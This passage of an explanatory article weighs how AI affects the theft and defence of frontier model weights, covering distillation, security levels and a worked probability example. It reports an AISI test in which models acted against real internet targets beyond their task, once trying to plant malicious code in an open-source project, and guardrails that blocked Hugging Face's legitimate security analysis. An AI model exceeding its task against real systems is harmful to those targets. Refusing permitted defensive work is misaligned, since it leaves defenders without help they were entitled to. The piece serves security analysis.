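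The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has provided some evidence that is less anecdotal. According to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models between 25 and 28 July. It removed the models' usual safeguards and gave them internet access. In ten runs, or about 8 percent, a model acted against real targets on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

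These figures measure how often models went beyond their task, not how often a determined attacker would succeed with their help. A different AISI evaluation is more relevant to theft. OpenAI cites it as evidence that models like GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex attacks over long periods. Neither result measures the chance of stealing weights that a frontier developer is defending.

AI probably weakens some protections more than others. Agents can search for software flaws continuously, but they help less with entering a guarded building or tampering with chips before delivery. SL4 measures such as isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data should therefore hold up better than SL2 and SL3 measures that rely on ordinary software being free of serious flaws.

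The motive to steal weights may also grow. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies say six Chinese AI companies have used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from the answers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Anthropic points out in its August report that stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive as developers block such methods. A developer that gets better at preventing distillation may therefore need stronger weight security.

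Defenders can use the same AI tools, and they have some advantages. They can search their own source code, repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, and, if they are frontier developers, use models that nobody else has yet. OpenAI, for example, runs automated attacks on its own defences, and SecurityWeek reports that the company expects AI to do most security work eventually.

Other defenders don't always get help from proprietary models. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to analyse the July attack because the guardrails on proprietary models had blocked its requests. OpenAI later gave the company special access, but an attacker with an unrestricted model wouldn't have been blocked at all.

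Whether AI helps defenders more than attackers depends on how thoroughly defenders use it. Suppose a system has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each. The attacker then has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one. If AI raises the chance per flaw to 50 percent but also helps the defender remove 18 of the 20 flaws, the attacker's overall chance falls to 75 percent. If the defender removes only ten, the attacker's overall chance rises to 99.9 percent.

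Security flaws are hardest to repair thoroughly in systems that change often. OpenAI's technical report notes that routine changes can accidentally open new gaps. A research cluster changes constantly, while a server that runs a finished model can keep the same software for months. A company whose models automate research would therefore have to find and repair flaws as fast as those models rewrite its code.
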